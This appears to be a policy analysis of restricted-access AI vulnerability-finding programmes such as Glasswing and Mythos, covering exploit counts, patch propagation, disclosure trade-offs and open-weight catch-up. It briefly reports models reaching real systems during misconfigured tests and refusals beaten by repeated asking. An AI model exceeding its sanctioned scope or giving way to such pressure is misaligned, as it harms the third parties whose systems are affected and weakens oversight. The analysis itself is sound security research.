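If protection halved the number of exploited flaws in protected products, that group would have about three fewer a month. If attackers instead exploited three more flaws in the products of "all other companies", the monthly total there would rise from 31 to 34, or about 10%. A 68% fall in the protected group, the largest that fits Mosk's data, would raise that total by only 14%.

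A group with 31 exploited flaws a month should have about 185 over six months. Chance would typically move that total by 14 in either direction. Displacement would add 19, which is only 1.4 times the chance variation, and researchers usually want an effect at least twice as large as that variation.

Real counts vary much more than that. VulnCheck added 32 flaws to its catalogue in January 2025 and 165 in June. The standard deviation of its monthly totals that year was about 35, roughly four times what chance alone would produce. If the counts for "all other companies" varied as much, a six-month average could easily be 19% too high or too low, and a 10% increase would be too small to detect. Some of the variation in the catalogue reflects when VulnCheck received evidence, so counting flaws by publication date should give steadier numbers.

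CISA's list would be misleading for measuring whether attacks moved to unprotected software. It includes 72% of the protected companies' exploited flaws but only 16% of those in the large remaining group. If three attacks a month moved from the protected companies' products to that group, the list would show about 2.2 fewer attacks on the former and 0.5 more on the latter. A researcher would conclude that 22% of the attacks had moved, when all of them had.

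Before anyone had Mythos, 1,265 of the 1,624 exploited flaws in the table (78%) were already in "all other companies". That group includes Samsung, Siemens and Dell as well as thousands of plugin developers, so it doesn't measure the long tail. But the protected companies accounted for only 14%, which limits how many attacks could move away from them, at least if each exploited flaw counts equally.

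### Which products attackers hit in early 2026

VulnCheck found 495 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives the numbers for the largest categories, and VulnCheck gives the one for AI products. The table compares these numbers with half of the 2025 total.

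| Kind of product | Half of 2025 total | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website management systems | 82 | 163 | +100% |
| Network edge devices | 96 | 68 | −29% |
| Server software | 52 | 40 | −23% |
| Operating systems | 33 | 44 | +33% |
| AI products | 7 | 28 | +300% |
| All products | 442 | 495 | +12% |

The doubling of flaws in website management systems may be a sign of displacement. Many of these flaws are in WordPress plugins, whose small developers mostly lacked access to restricted models. On 9 July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's alert *Large-scale exploitation campaign targeting website content management systems (CMS)* warned that attackers around the world were scanning for vulnerable sites and planting web shells, small programs that let them control a site remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Australian Cyber Agency Warns of Global CMS Exploitation Campaign*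 reported that many small and medium-sized Australian businesses were affected.

But attackers probably didn't switch from protected products. Operating systems are the best-protected category in the table, and the number of exploited flaws in them rose too. Half of the period also came before Glasswing began, and specialist firms have been reporting more plugin flaws since 2024.

The numbers don't fit displacement well either. Mosk's figures imply that attackers eventually exploit about eight of the flaws that the protected companies publish each month. If attackers had abandoned all of these from April to June, they would have dropped about 25 exploits. Website systems had 81 more exploited flaws than half of the 2025 total, so displacement could explain the whole increase only if each abandoned exploit freed enough time for three or more plugin exploits. That is possible, because plugins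 are far easier to break than Windows, but the people who plant web shells on small businesses' sites probably weren't writing Windows exploits in March.

The fall in edge devices includes both protected and unprotected vendors. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos from the start, while Fortinet, SonicWall and D-Link were not launch partners. VulnCheck lists all five among the vendors with newly exploited flaws, so attackers were still targeting both groups. The rise in AI products is easier to explain by their growing popularity. Companies give these products access to valuable data and passwords. VulnCheck saw attackers steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners in one of them, Langflow.

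CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities shows a similar pattern for large vendors. *What Attackers Actually Exploited* (Sethuraman, 2026) counts 75 additions between April and June, compared with an average of 61 a quarter in 2025. Of the 75, 15 were in Microsoft products and 7 in Cisco's, so two of the most heavily protected vendors still accounted for 29% of additions in the three months after the launch.

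Attackers seem to have become faster at turning public information about flaws into exploits, perhaps with AI. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found 75 flaws that were first exploited between one and 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. It found 116 that were exploited on or before the day of publication, slightly under half of the 256 in 2025. Faster exploitation of published flaws would expose slow patchers to more attacks whether or not anyone had hardened Windows.

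All of these comparisons depend on which firm's count is used. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 exploited flaws for the same six months, fewer than half of VulnCheck's 495. A change in a firm's monitoring can therefore be mistaken for a change in attackers' behavior.

### A test that could find displacement

A better test would look where displaced attackers are most likely to go, instead of searching the whole of "all other companies". It would need three groups of products, chosen from information that predates access:

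- Protected products (P), such as the firewalls of a company with Mythos.
- Near substitutes (S), such as firewalls from small vendors without it.
- Comparison products (C), from equally small vendors in fields where the market leader had no access either.

If X is the number of exploited flaws in a group each month, the equation would be:

log E(Xgₜ) = αg + δₜ + βP·Pg·Postₜ + βS·Sg·Postₜ

E(X) is the expected count, and the constants for each group g and month t serve the same purpose as in Mosk's equation. Pg and Sg are each 1 for products in the corresponding group and 0 for others, and Postₜ becomes 1 when the market leader in that field gets access. Displacement requires a negative βP and a positive βS. If protection has spread to the substitutes, βS should be negative too.

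The comparison products (C) are included to separate displacement from the effect of better attack tools. Better tools should increase exploited flaws in both the substitutes (S) and C. δₜ will absorb that shared increase, so only a further rise in S would count as displacement. The study should also use leaders that received access at different times, so that researchers can check whether attacks on each leader's substitutes rose after that leader received access.

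The same shift would be much easier to see in a smaller group. Suppose the near substitutes usually have four exploited flaws a month and gain all three a month that the protected products lost. Their yearly total would rise from 48 to 84. Chance would typically change the total by about seven, so a rise of 36 would stand out even if the real counts varied twice as much. If the attacks instead spread across thousands of unrelated products, this test would miss them, and so would a count of the whole long tail.

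Detection must be equally good in all the groups and must not change over time. VulnCheck runs "canaries", real systems that it leaves vulnerable so it can watch attackers break in. They recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, only 12 of which were on CISA's list. A fixed set of canaries running both protected and unprotected products would allow a much fairer comparison than news of attacks, which depends on who is investigating. Researchers would also have to wait more than 90 days for software that few people monitor, because the first evidence of an attack on Chinese products arrived a median of 175 days after publication.

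The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm. Insurers' claims and incident-response firms' records could show how many customers of each product attackers had reached. Some of these records also identify the attackers. If they showed that a gang had switched from breaking into companies through protected firewalls to using a small vendor's firewalls, that would be especially strong evidence of displacement.

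The test would also require knowing which vendors had access and from what date. Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June. If a researcher mistakenly counts some of them as unprotected substitutes, their improved security will lower βS and hide displacement that did occur.

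## Do fixes to shared code protect the software outside the programmes?

Most programs contain code that their makers took from someone else. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a shared library and the library's maintainers fix it, the fix can protect a payroll program that uses the library, even if the program's makers have no access to Mythos. This is probably the main way restricted access could help unprotected software. But it works only if the payroll company adopts the new version of the library and its customers install the update. Customers who never get the fix may be worse off, because attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw.

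### How a fix spreads

Programmers call the project that maintains shared code "upstream" and the products that include copies of it "downstream". The curl project's library, libcurl, moves data over the internet in an estimated thirty billion installations, including phones, cars, printers and ovens. In autumn 2026 its maintainers learned of a flaw that they rated "high", a level they had used only twice since 2021. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that they would bring their next release forward to 14 October. A fix like this one has to pass through several hands:

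1. The maintainers write the fix and keep the details private until the release. They give advance notice to a mailing list for makers of operating systems and to curl's paying customers.
2. Linux distributions, which bundle open-source programs into complete operating systems, add the fix to the versions they supply.
3. Makers of other products that contain libcurl replace their copy and release an update.
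4. Users install the updates.

Linux distributions usually pass fixes on quickly, so a small company that runs its website on a supported version can benefit from Mythos without knowing it.

Fixes to shared code are harder to deliver to the private copies that applications install for themselves. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company whose security scanner had found an outdated libcurl file in a Windows system folder. The company wanted the curl project to update the file. But thousands of Windows applications use libcurl, many install their own copy, and only whoever built that copy can safely replace it, so the company would first have to work out which application the file belonged to. Some software makers build libcurl into the application itself, which leaves no separate file for a scanner to check.

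Unsupported devices are another obstacle. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Anthropic reported in May that wolfSSL had fixed it, but an unsupported router or camera that contains the library will still have the flaw.

Chainguard's work showed that users of old versions may not learn that they have a problem. For example, when the maintainers of Tomcat, a popular web server for Java programs, dealt with a flaw in newer versions in 2023, they neither checked nor fixed the old version 8.0 (Plate, 2025). Plate also compared two databases of flaws in Java packages and found that they listed different packages as affected in 45% of cases.

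Fixes can also fail to reach the version people are using. Developers usually make a fix in the main branch, the code that will become the next version, and then have to copy it into the current version, which they call backporting. In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, says he has found thousands of missing backports. Most of the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Some had no automatic system for backporting, and others had one that they forgot to use or that didn't work. His scan was ongoing, so some of these cases may turn out to be harmless, but he says they include serious flaws in popular projects.

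Even a well-publicised fix can take years to reach everyone. Orca Security reports that 46% of organisations are still exposed to Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j. Orca sells security products, and it may count an organisation as exposed because of one forgotten copy, though one copy may also be enough for an attacker.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Besides giving its partners access, Anthropic scans open-source code itself and tells the maintainers what it finds. Its public dashboard gives the totals up to 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded some earlier totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

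| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms had reviewed | – | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms judged real | – | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports that maintainers had answered | – | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

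A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that no one has checked yet. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May.

The patched share is much higher for reports that an outside firm reviewed before Anthropic sent them. Anthropic sent 1,862 of these and 3,225 without that review. Lbath and colleagues counted 165 fixes among the unreviewed reports (about 5%), which leaves about 464 among the reviewed ones (about 25%). Timing doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a larger share of the unreviewed reports had already gone out by May. Severity probably explains much of it. The outside firms concentrate on serious flaws, while Claude had rated only 175 of the 1,129 unreviewed reports sent by May as high or critical.

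VulnCheck gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Its figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one line for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
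|---|---|
| Reported | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports, so the other 412 patched flaws are probably among those the ledger still lists as reported. One likely reason is that the dashboard counts a patch as soon as maintainers release it, while Anthropic keeps the details secret for around 45 days after that. VulnCheck also noticed what looks like a bug in how the ledger labels its entries. Either way, 629 is the better estimate of how many fixes exist.

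VulnCheck also compares its 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which understates the fix rate because maintainers have not received most of them. But a fix rate of 12% of reports after seven months is still low.

VulnCheck and Anthropic also disagree about duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "duplicate" in the ledger means that two of its own findings turned out to be the same flaw, but VulnCheck takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. VulnCheck is right, though, to be wary of Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed candidates are true positives. That figure includes real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it overstates how many new problems each review uncovers.

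These numbers don't measure how widely the fixes have been adopted. Anthropic warns that an upstream patch may not be widely installed, and nobody has published a count of the downstream products that include the 629 fixes.

### Mostly popular projects

Anthropic chose projects by how widely people use them. It said in May that it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, which together support much of the internet and much of Anthropic's own infrastructure. The flaws it has since made public include some in Linux, OpenSSL and the PostgreSQL database.

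Some smaller projects appear too, such as libass, which draws subtitles in video players, and open62541, which helps industrial machines exchange data. These have far fewer developers than Linux, but many other products depend on them. The closest project to regional software is probably DHIS2, which health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect health data. About 40% of the CVEs on the dashboard come from three projects: wolfSSL, LibreOffice and FreeRDP, a tool for controlling a computer remotely.

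A fix to widely used code such as libexpat, which reads a common type of data file, can reach thousands of small programs whose makers would never have applied for access. But it can't repair the code those makers wrote themselves. If a payroll program lets any employee open the boss's payslip, the mistake is almost certainly in the program's own code, which Anthropic can't scan unless the maker gives it access.

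### More reports than maintainers can handle

By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. Anthropic said that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the flaws that had not yet been patched.

Checking was also slow at Anthropic. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings without human review to maintainers who sign up. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these findings come without the usual 90-day deadline for publication, though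 a deadline may begin if Anthropic later confirms the flaw. Projects can pause the reports or leave the service.

According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and user security, and usually turns away new projects and modified copies of existing ones. It is meant for teams that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This rule is reasonable, because a volunteer with a backlog would gain little from a longer list of flaws, but it means the projects most in need of help benefit least from the service.

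In early tests of the scanner, professional testers assessed 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known, and one wrong. A member of the OpenSSL team told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as human-written ones, and sometimes better.

The curl project had a worse experience. It joined at the end of October, and on 5 November it received 45 vulnerability reports in a single email. In VulnCheck's interim count of 34 of them, the maintainers had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The final result for all 45, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, was five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 ordinary bugs. Three other reports didn't describe bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the vulnerability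 it warned about.

The 85 out of 97 and the 5 out of 45 are less contradictory than they look. The testers assessed only findings the scanner had rated high or critical, whereas it had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings low and the other medium. The curl maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Curl is also among the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind. A Mythos scan in the spring had found only one real vulnerability in it, also of low severity, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. A library that nobody has examined for ten years would probably have worse flaws.

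Still, 41 of the 45 reports described something that needed fixing, and most of the suggested patches needed human work. This work may have prevented few or no attacks. SecurityWeek noted earlier in the year that there were no public reports of attackers using any of the 188 curl flaws that then had CVEs.

To cope, the curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. Since 26 October they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, but sees no way to avoid it.

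### When discovery outruns repair

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats this problem as a queue. If B is the number of known flaws waiting for a fix, it changes at the rate

dB/dt = a − r

where a is the rate at which new flaws needing action arrive and r is the rate at which the team fixes them. As long as flaws are waiting, r equals the team's capacity, μ. Arrivals depend on how many undiscovered flaws the software contains:

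a = θ·k·λ·U

Here U is the number of undiscovered flaws, λ is the share of them that people would find each week without AI, k is how many times faster AI makes the search, and θ is the share of findings that need action. The queue is stable only if a is less than μ. The team can therefore cope with a speed-up of at most

k = μ/(θ·λ·U)

Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws. People find one a week, half of those they find need action, and the maintainers can fix two a week. The maintainers can keep up if AI makes the search up to four times faster. If it becomes ten times faster, five flaws needing action arrive each week, and the backlog grows by three a week at first.

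The queue needn't grow forever. If the developers add no new flaws, there are gradually fewer left to find, and in this example the queue peaks at about 117 after 92 weeks and then shrinks. In reality developers keep adding flaws, and in the long run people can't find them faster than developers add them, however good the search becomes. If this team adds three a week, about 1.5 a week will eventually need action, which it can handle, but if it adds six, the queue will never clear. Better search therefore brings years of work forward, but whether the team ever catches up depends on how carefully it writes new code and how quickly it fixes existing flaws.

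Anthropic's totals suggest that many projects still have a growing queue of unfixed flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At those rates, the total queue must have grown unless fewer than about 15% of the new reports needed a fix. The comparison is rough, because patches lag behind reports, Anthropic may miss some patches, and each of the 680 projects has its own queue. But at curl, about 90% of the OSS Scanner reports described a real bug. Only 11% described a vulnerability, so a project can control its queue partly by ignoring bugs that aren't vulnerabilities.

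Fixing the most dangerous flaws first requires someone to sort the reports. In Faghani's model, teams sort less accurately once they have more reports than they can check, so dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. A project with 100 reports and one maintainer could easily fix ten minor flaws before the dangerous ones.

Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through an organisation with 260 connected systems, with AI making discovery eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.66, compared with 0.83 when the organisation instead made it harder for attackers to move between systems. Doing both lowered it to 0.62. Repair therefore helped more in this simulation, which used a network with a few highly connected machines, although the paper's summary suggests that separating systems can help more than faster repair in such networks.

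The simulation uses invented parameter values and can't show whether finding more flaws makes users less safe. It assumes that a flaw adds to the danger only once someone has discovered it, so the simulated risk automatically rises as the queue grows. In practice, attackers may already know about a flaw that defenders haven't found, and may not know about one that Anthropic has reported privately. The queue's effect on users therefore depends on how much attackers can learn from it.

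### What a fix gives away

Stenberg says that whenever curl announces fixes, many researchers immediately use AI models to check them for omissions and look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Attackers can do the same, and a growing share of fixes are incomplete or can be bypassed, according to *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026).

A missing backport is a particular problem because the fix in the main branch makes the flaw public while the released version still contains it. Attackers can then learn of the flaw from the fix instead of finding it from scratch, and even users who install every update remain vulnerable.

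Maintainers of important projects often try to prevent this with an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until everyone involved can release a fix on the same day. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes are becoming less effective. He argues that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so projects need to patch and release faster.

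Something close to this happened in October 2026 with PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other website systems. Its maintainers had told users a critical fix was coming, but an exploit leaked before they could release the fix. Checkmarx's *PHP2Noise* (2026) reports that people posted alleged exploits within hours, along with fake advice on how to stay safe. It isn't clear how many of the exploits worked, or whether AI contributed to the leak. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) describes fixes as "only the beginning" in its title, and in this case millions of website owners or their hosting companies still had to install them.

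Embargoes also favour those who are already well protected. When curl has a serious flaw, operating system makers and curl's paying customers can prepare in advance. A small company that copied libcurl into its product five years ago finds out on the same day as the attackers. Details of curl's less serious flaws may now be public for several weeks before they enter the CVE database, which many companies' scanners rely on. An attacker who follows the project can learn about such a flaw well before a company that waits for its scanner. These companies also seem to have less time to respond than they used to, because attackers were exploiting published flaws much faster in early 2026.

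### When a fix does more good than harm

Suppose 100,000 people use software that contains a flawed library. Without a public fix, there is a 5% chance that attackers will find the flaw within a year and break into every vulnerable computer. A public fix would make the flaw easier to find, raising the chance to 20%, but only people who hadn't updated would still be vulnerable.

| Share of users who update | Expected break-ins without the fix | Expected break-ins with the fix |
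|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 75% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 30% | 5,000 | 14,000 |

In general, if p₀ is the chance of an attack without the fix, p₁ is the chance with it, and u is the share of users who update, the fix reduces total harm when

(1 − u)·p₁ < p₀

People who don't update face four times the risk in every row, because the fix makes their software easier to attack. A researcher measuring displacement might well count the extra attacks, since they result from protecting other users, even though no attacker has given up on a hardened target.

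Shared fixes should therefore help most where updates are automatic, such as on supported phones and Linux systems, even if the makers of small programs do nothing. They are most likely to do harm where the library is built into an abandoned product or an unsupported device. In those cases u is close to zero, so users face the extra risk with almost none of the protection.

As attackers' tools improve, a public fix becomes more likely to reduce total harm. If attackers would have a 15% chance of finding the flaw without the fix, only a quarter of users need to update for the fix to reduce total harm, instead of three quarters. If attackers would find the flaw anyway, a public fix harms nobody. People who can't update are therefore most likely to be harmed by a fix during the head start, when it may reveal flaws that attackers couldn't yet have found themselves.

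The flaws Anthropic found seem to have caused little harm so far. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of them, including one in Ghost, a system for publishing blogs and newsletters. It doesn't say whether the attackers learned about either flaw from the fix. If most flaws attract no attackers even after publication, the danger to people who don't update comes mainly from a few severe flaws, such as Log4Shell, in very widely copied code.

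## Would wider or differently designed access leave less software exposed?

Wider access protects more software only if the new users can repair what they find before attackers have a similar model. That depends partly on what they get access to. In May 2025, eleven months before Glasswing, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) introduced the term "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*. The term means shaping who can use AI hacking tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS recommended promoting low-risk tools to everyone, controlling who gets riskier ones, and denying access by default to the most dangerous. Some defenders would still get early access to the most dangerous tools so that they could prepare.

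AI companies have since tried several designs.

| Design | Who gains first? | What do attackers gain? | Who does the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small closed group | Makers of very widely used software, and their users | Very little, unless a member leaks access | The members' own engineers |
| Staged expansion by vetting | Organisations and people who apply and pass | More accounts to steal or misuse | Each new member |
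| Hosted scanning that returns only findings | Paying customers with their own code | Possibly lists of flaws in code they have copied | The customer, starting from suggested patches |
| Scanning on a project's behalf | Maintainers without the money or time to scan | Little, if the reports stay private | Usually still the maintainer |
| General release | Anyone with the time and skill to use the model | The model itself, perhaps with safeguards | Whoever is willing, though maintainers must check the fixes |

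### A few large organisations, or many vetted ones

Access is hardest for attackers to exploit when only a small group has it. Suppose each approved organisation has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking access, through a dishonest employee or a stolen login. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. However, the AI company can close a misused account, so a leak may give an attacker a few weeks of use rather than a permanent copy of the model.

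Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, make the best case for restricting access at first. They compare it to a Covid lockdown, which gives people time to make and distribute a vaccine. Both worked on the IAPS report, which had proposed coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three organisations became Glasswing partners.

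They also criticise restricted access for drawing a sharp line between "haves and have-nots" and making it hard for outsiders to check what AI companies claim. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities are often what Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organisations. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Just Gave Defenders a Firehose. They’re Already Drowning* (2026) similarly complains that Glasswing does a great deal for its forty-odd members but much less for defenders who can't fix the flaws they already know about. The usual reply is that a hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but those repairs don't fix flaws in the hospital's scheduling system.

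In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the reported flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published many more details, and maintainers have patched several hundred more flaws. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who argued similarly, noting that GPT‑5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 to everyone with safeguards, which was a real alternative to Glasswing.

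R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that there is a better strategy than tiered access, because defenders still have to find and patch flaws, as they always have. Ee and Kraprayoon answer that patching takes time. A bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, for example, a CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world. Developers and system administrators therefore have to test fixes, and a head start gives them time to do so.

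Vetting more organisations partly answers the complaint about small defenders. When Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion in June, it said it wanted to give many more organisations Mythos-class help with specific defensive tasks. It opened its verification tiers in October. OpenAI widened access sooner and further, describing its approach as "controlled acceleration". But vetting still favours organisations with somebody who knows the programme exists and has time to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon think neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into better defence where it is most needed.

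Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, also call the two companies' programmes important but limited, and want the US government to lead a wider scheme. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest it could choose which defenders to help first, adapt the models to the systems those defenders run, and send engineers to work alongside them. This would cost far more than approving applications, but it would also help organisations that could never write a good application.

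### Findings without the model

Anthropic argues that hosted scanning customers can't steer the model towards an attack because they receive only findings. Each finding from a Mythos 5 scan comes with a type, a severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. Anthropic is also building the model into security products, and argues that this is the fastest way to reach hospitals and utilities because they already use such products.

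Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do this by itself. They argue that security vendors have little reason to build products for small groups of customers with unusual systems. But they note that managed security providers, which look after other companies' defences, already have many customers and could pass on the benefits quickly. A dentist whose IT provider uses Mythos 5 might be safer without having heard of it, though a dentist with no IT provider would not benefit.

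Withholding exploits now protects software less than it might seem to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM‑5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker might copy an open-source program into a company's private repository, have it scanned, and give the suggested patch to such a model to turn into an exploit. Anthropic limits scans to code that the customer owns, but ownership of a copied program is hard to verify. The attacker would still need a paid company account, which creates a record and gives Anthropic a chance to detect the misuse.

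The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) gives another reason to share only a model's findings with customers. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. The incidents show the danger of letting a strong model act freely on a network, but they happened in Anthropic's own tests, so restricting customers to findings wouldn't have prevented them.

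Hosted scanning suits a small vendor that has programmers and a working update system. It is easier to use than the full model because the vendor doesn't have to learn how to direct a security investigation. It does little for a volunteer who can't pay or a company that no longer has any programmers.

### Scanning on a project's behalf

If Anthropic does the scanning, as it does with OSS Scanner, a volunteer doesn't have to buy or run anything. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that some maintainers of large projects had asked for everything the model found, including findings no person had checked. A large project may accept some wrong reports to get findings faster, but a single volunteer may not.

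Central scanning also avoids duplicate reports, which multiply as more people get the same tools. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. OpenSSL's team told Poireault in August that its security inbox was getting roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine. If 20 companies scan the same library with the same model, its maintainer may get 20 reports of a flaw that a single scanner could report once.

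None of this provides people to write the fixes. Anthropic's longer-term goal is to automate most of the checking and patching. For critical infrastructure, it announced a programme on 8 October in which its own engineers and security companies such as Dragos and Accenture work directly with operators, starting with a small group. On-site help comes closer to doing the repairs than the other designs do, but it would be hard to offer to thousands of small vendors.

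### Releasing the model to everyone

General release is the only design in which nobody has to ask for permission, so a small vendor in Ukraine could scan its code on the first day. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. In a reply also quoted by The Next Web, Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

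Delangue is right that a defence can be copied very easily, but it still has to be installed, and the hospital Papadatos describes is slow to do that for reasons a better model won't remove. General release most helps defenders held back mainly by lack of access, such as a competent vendor in a country without Glasswing members.

Safeguards could reduce what attackers gain, but they are weak on models that people can download. UK AISI found that DeepSeek's V4‑Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and that asking again a few times overcame the refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

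Removing dangerous knowledge before release might last longer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the model remains very capable, and it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's latest tests.

### How long does the head start last?

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, estimated in April that open-weight models would need about six months to catch up at finding vulnerabilities. Measurements since then suggest he was close. AISI estimated that two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months, with the longer lag on simulated company networks. AISI is less confident in the network result because it used only a few networks.

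*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) combined many cyber tests into one score and found a similar gap for the newer GLM‑5.3. The latest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which used three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

| Source | Open-weight model | Matches closed models from | Lag |
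|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM‑5.2 (June 2026) | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM‑5.2 (June 2026) | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM‑5.3 | 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | June 2026 | About 5 months |

Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, according to Epoch AI. So by AISI's latest measure, attackers could download a model roughly as strong as Mythos Preview about seven months after Glasswing began. The launch partners had access for those seven months, organisations that joined in June had about five months, and those that waited for the October tiers had little more than one.

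The head start may be longer for some kinds of attack. The simulated networks test whether a model can break into and move through a company's systems, which is different from finding a new flaw in a browser. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found the earlier Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at writing browser exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be well behind Mythos 5 in this area. Neither model completed the hardest of the new networks.

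Attackers also gain from low prices. At the prices AISI used, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4‑Pro. V4‑Pro got less far, but criminals targeting many neglected servers may still prefer it because it is cheaper.

Each new closed model gives defenders another head start. Defenders with Mythos 5.2 can now look for flaws that Kimi K3.1 Pro would miss. But restricting access to Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 no longer does much to delay attackers looking for flaws that Mythos Preview could find in April. This strengthens the case for releasing older models more widely once open-weight models match them, at least for the skills on which they match.

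### Who can finish repairs in time?

Suppose a fix is ready m months after a defender gets access, and users then install it at a steady rate, so that it reaches 90% of them after another d months. If the head start lasts H months and H is greater than m, the share of users protected when it ends is

1 − 0.1^((H − m)/d)

If H is less than m, nobody is protected. The next table uses invented values for m and d, but six months to reach 90% of machines fits the research that Allodi and colleagues cite.

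| Software | m | d | Protected after 1 month | After 5 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server software | 3 | 6 | 0% | 54% | 78% | 97% |
| Certified medical device | 9 | 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
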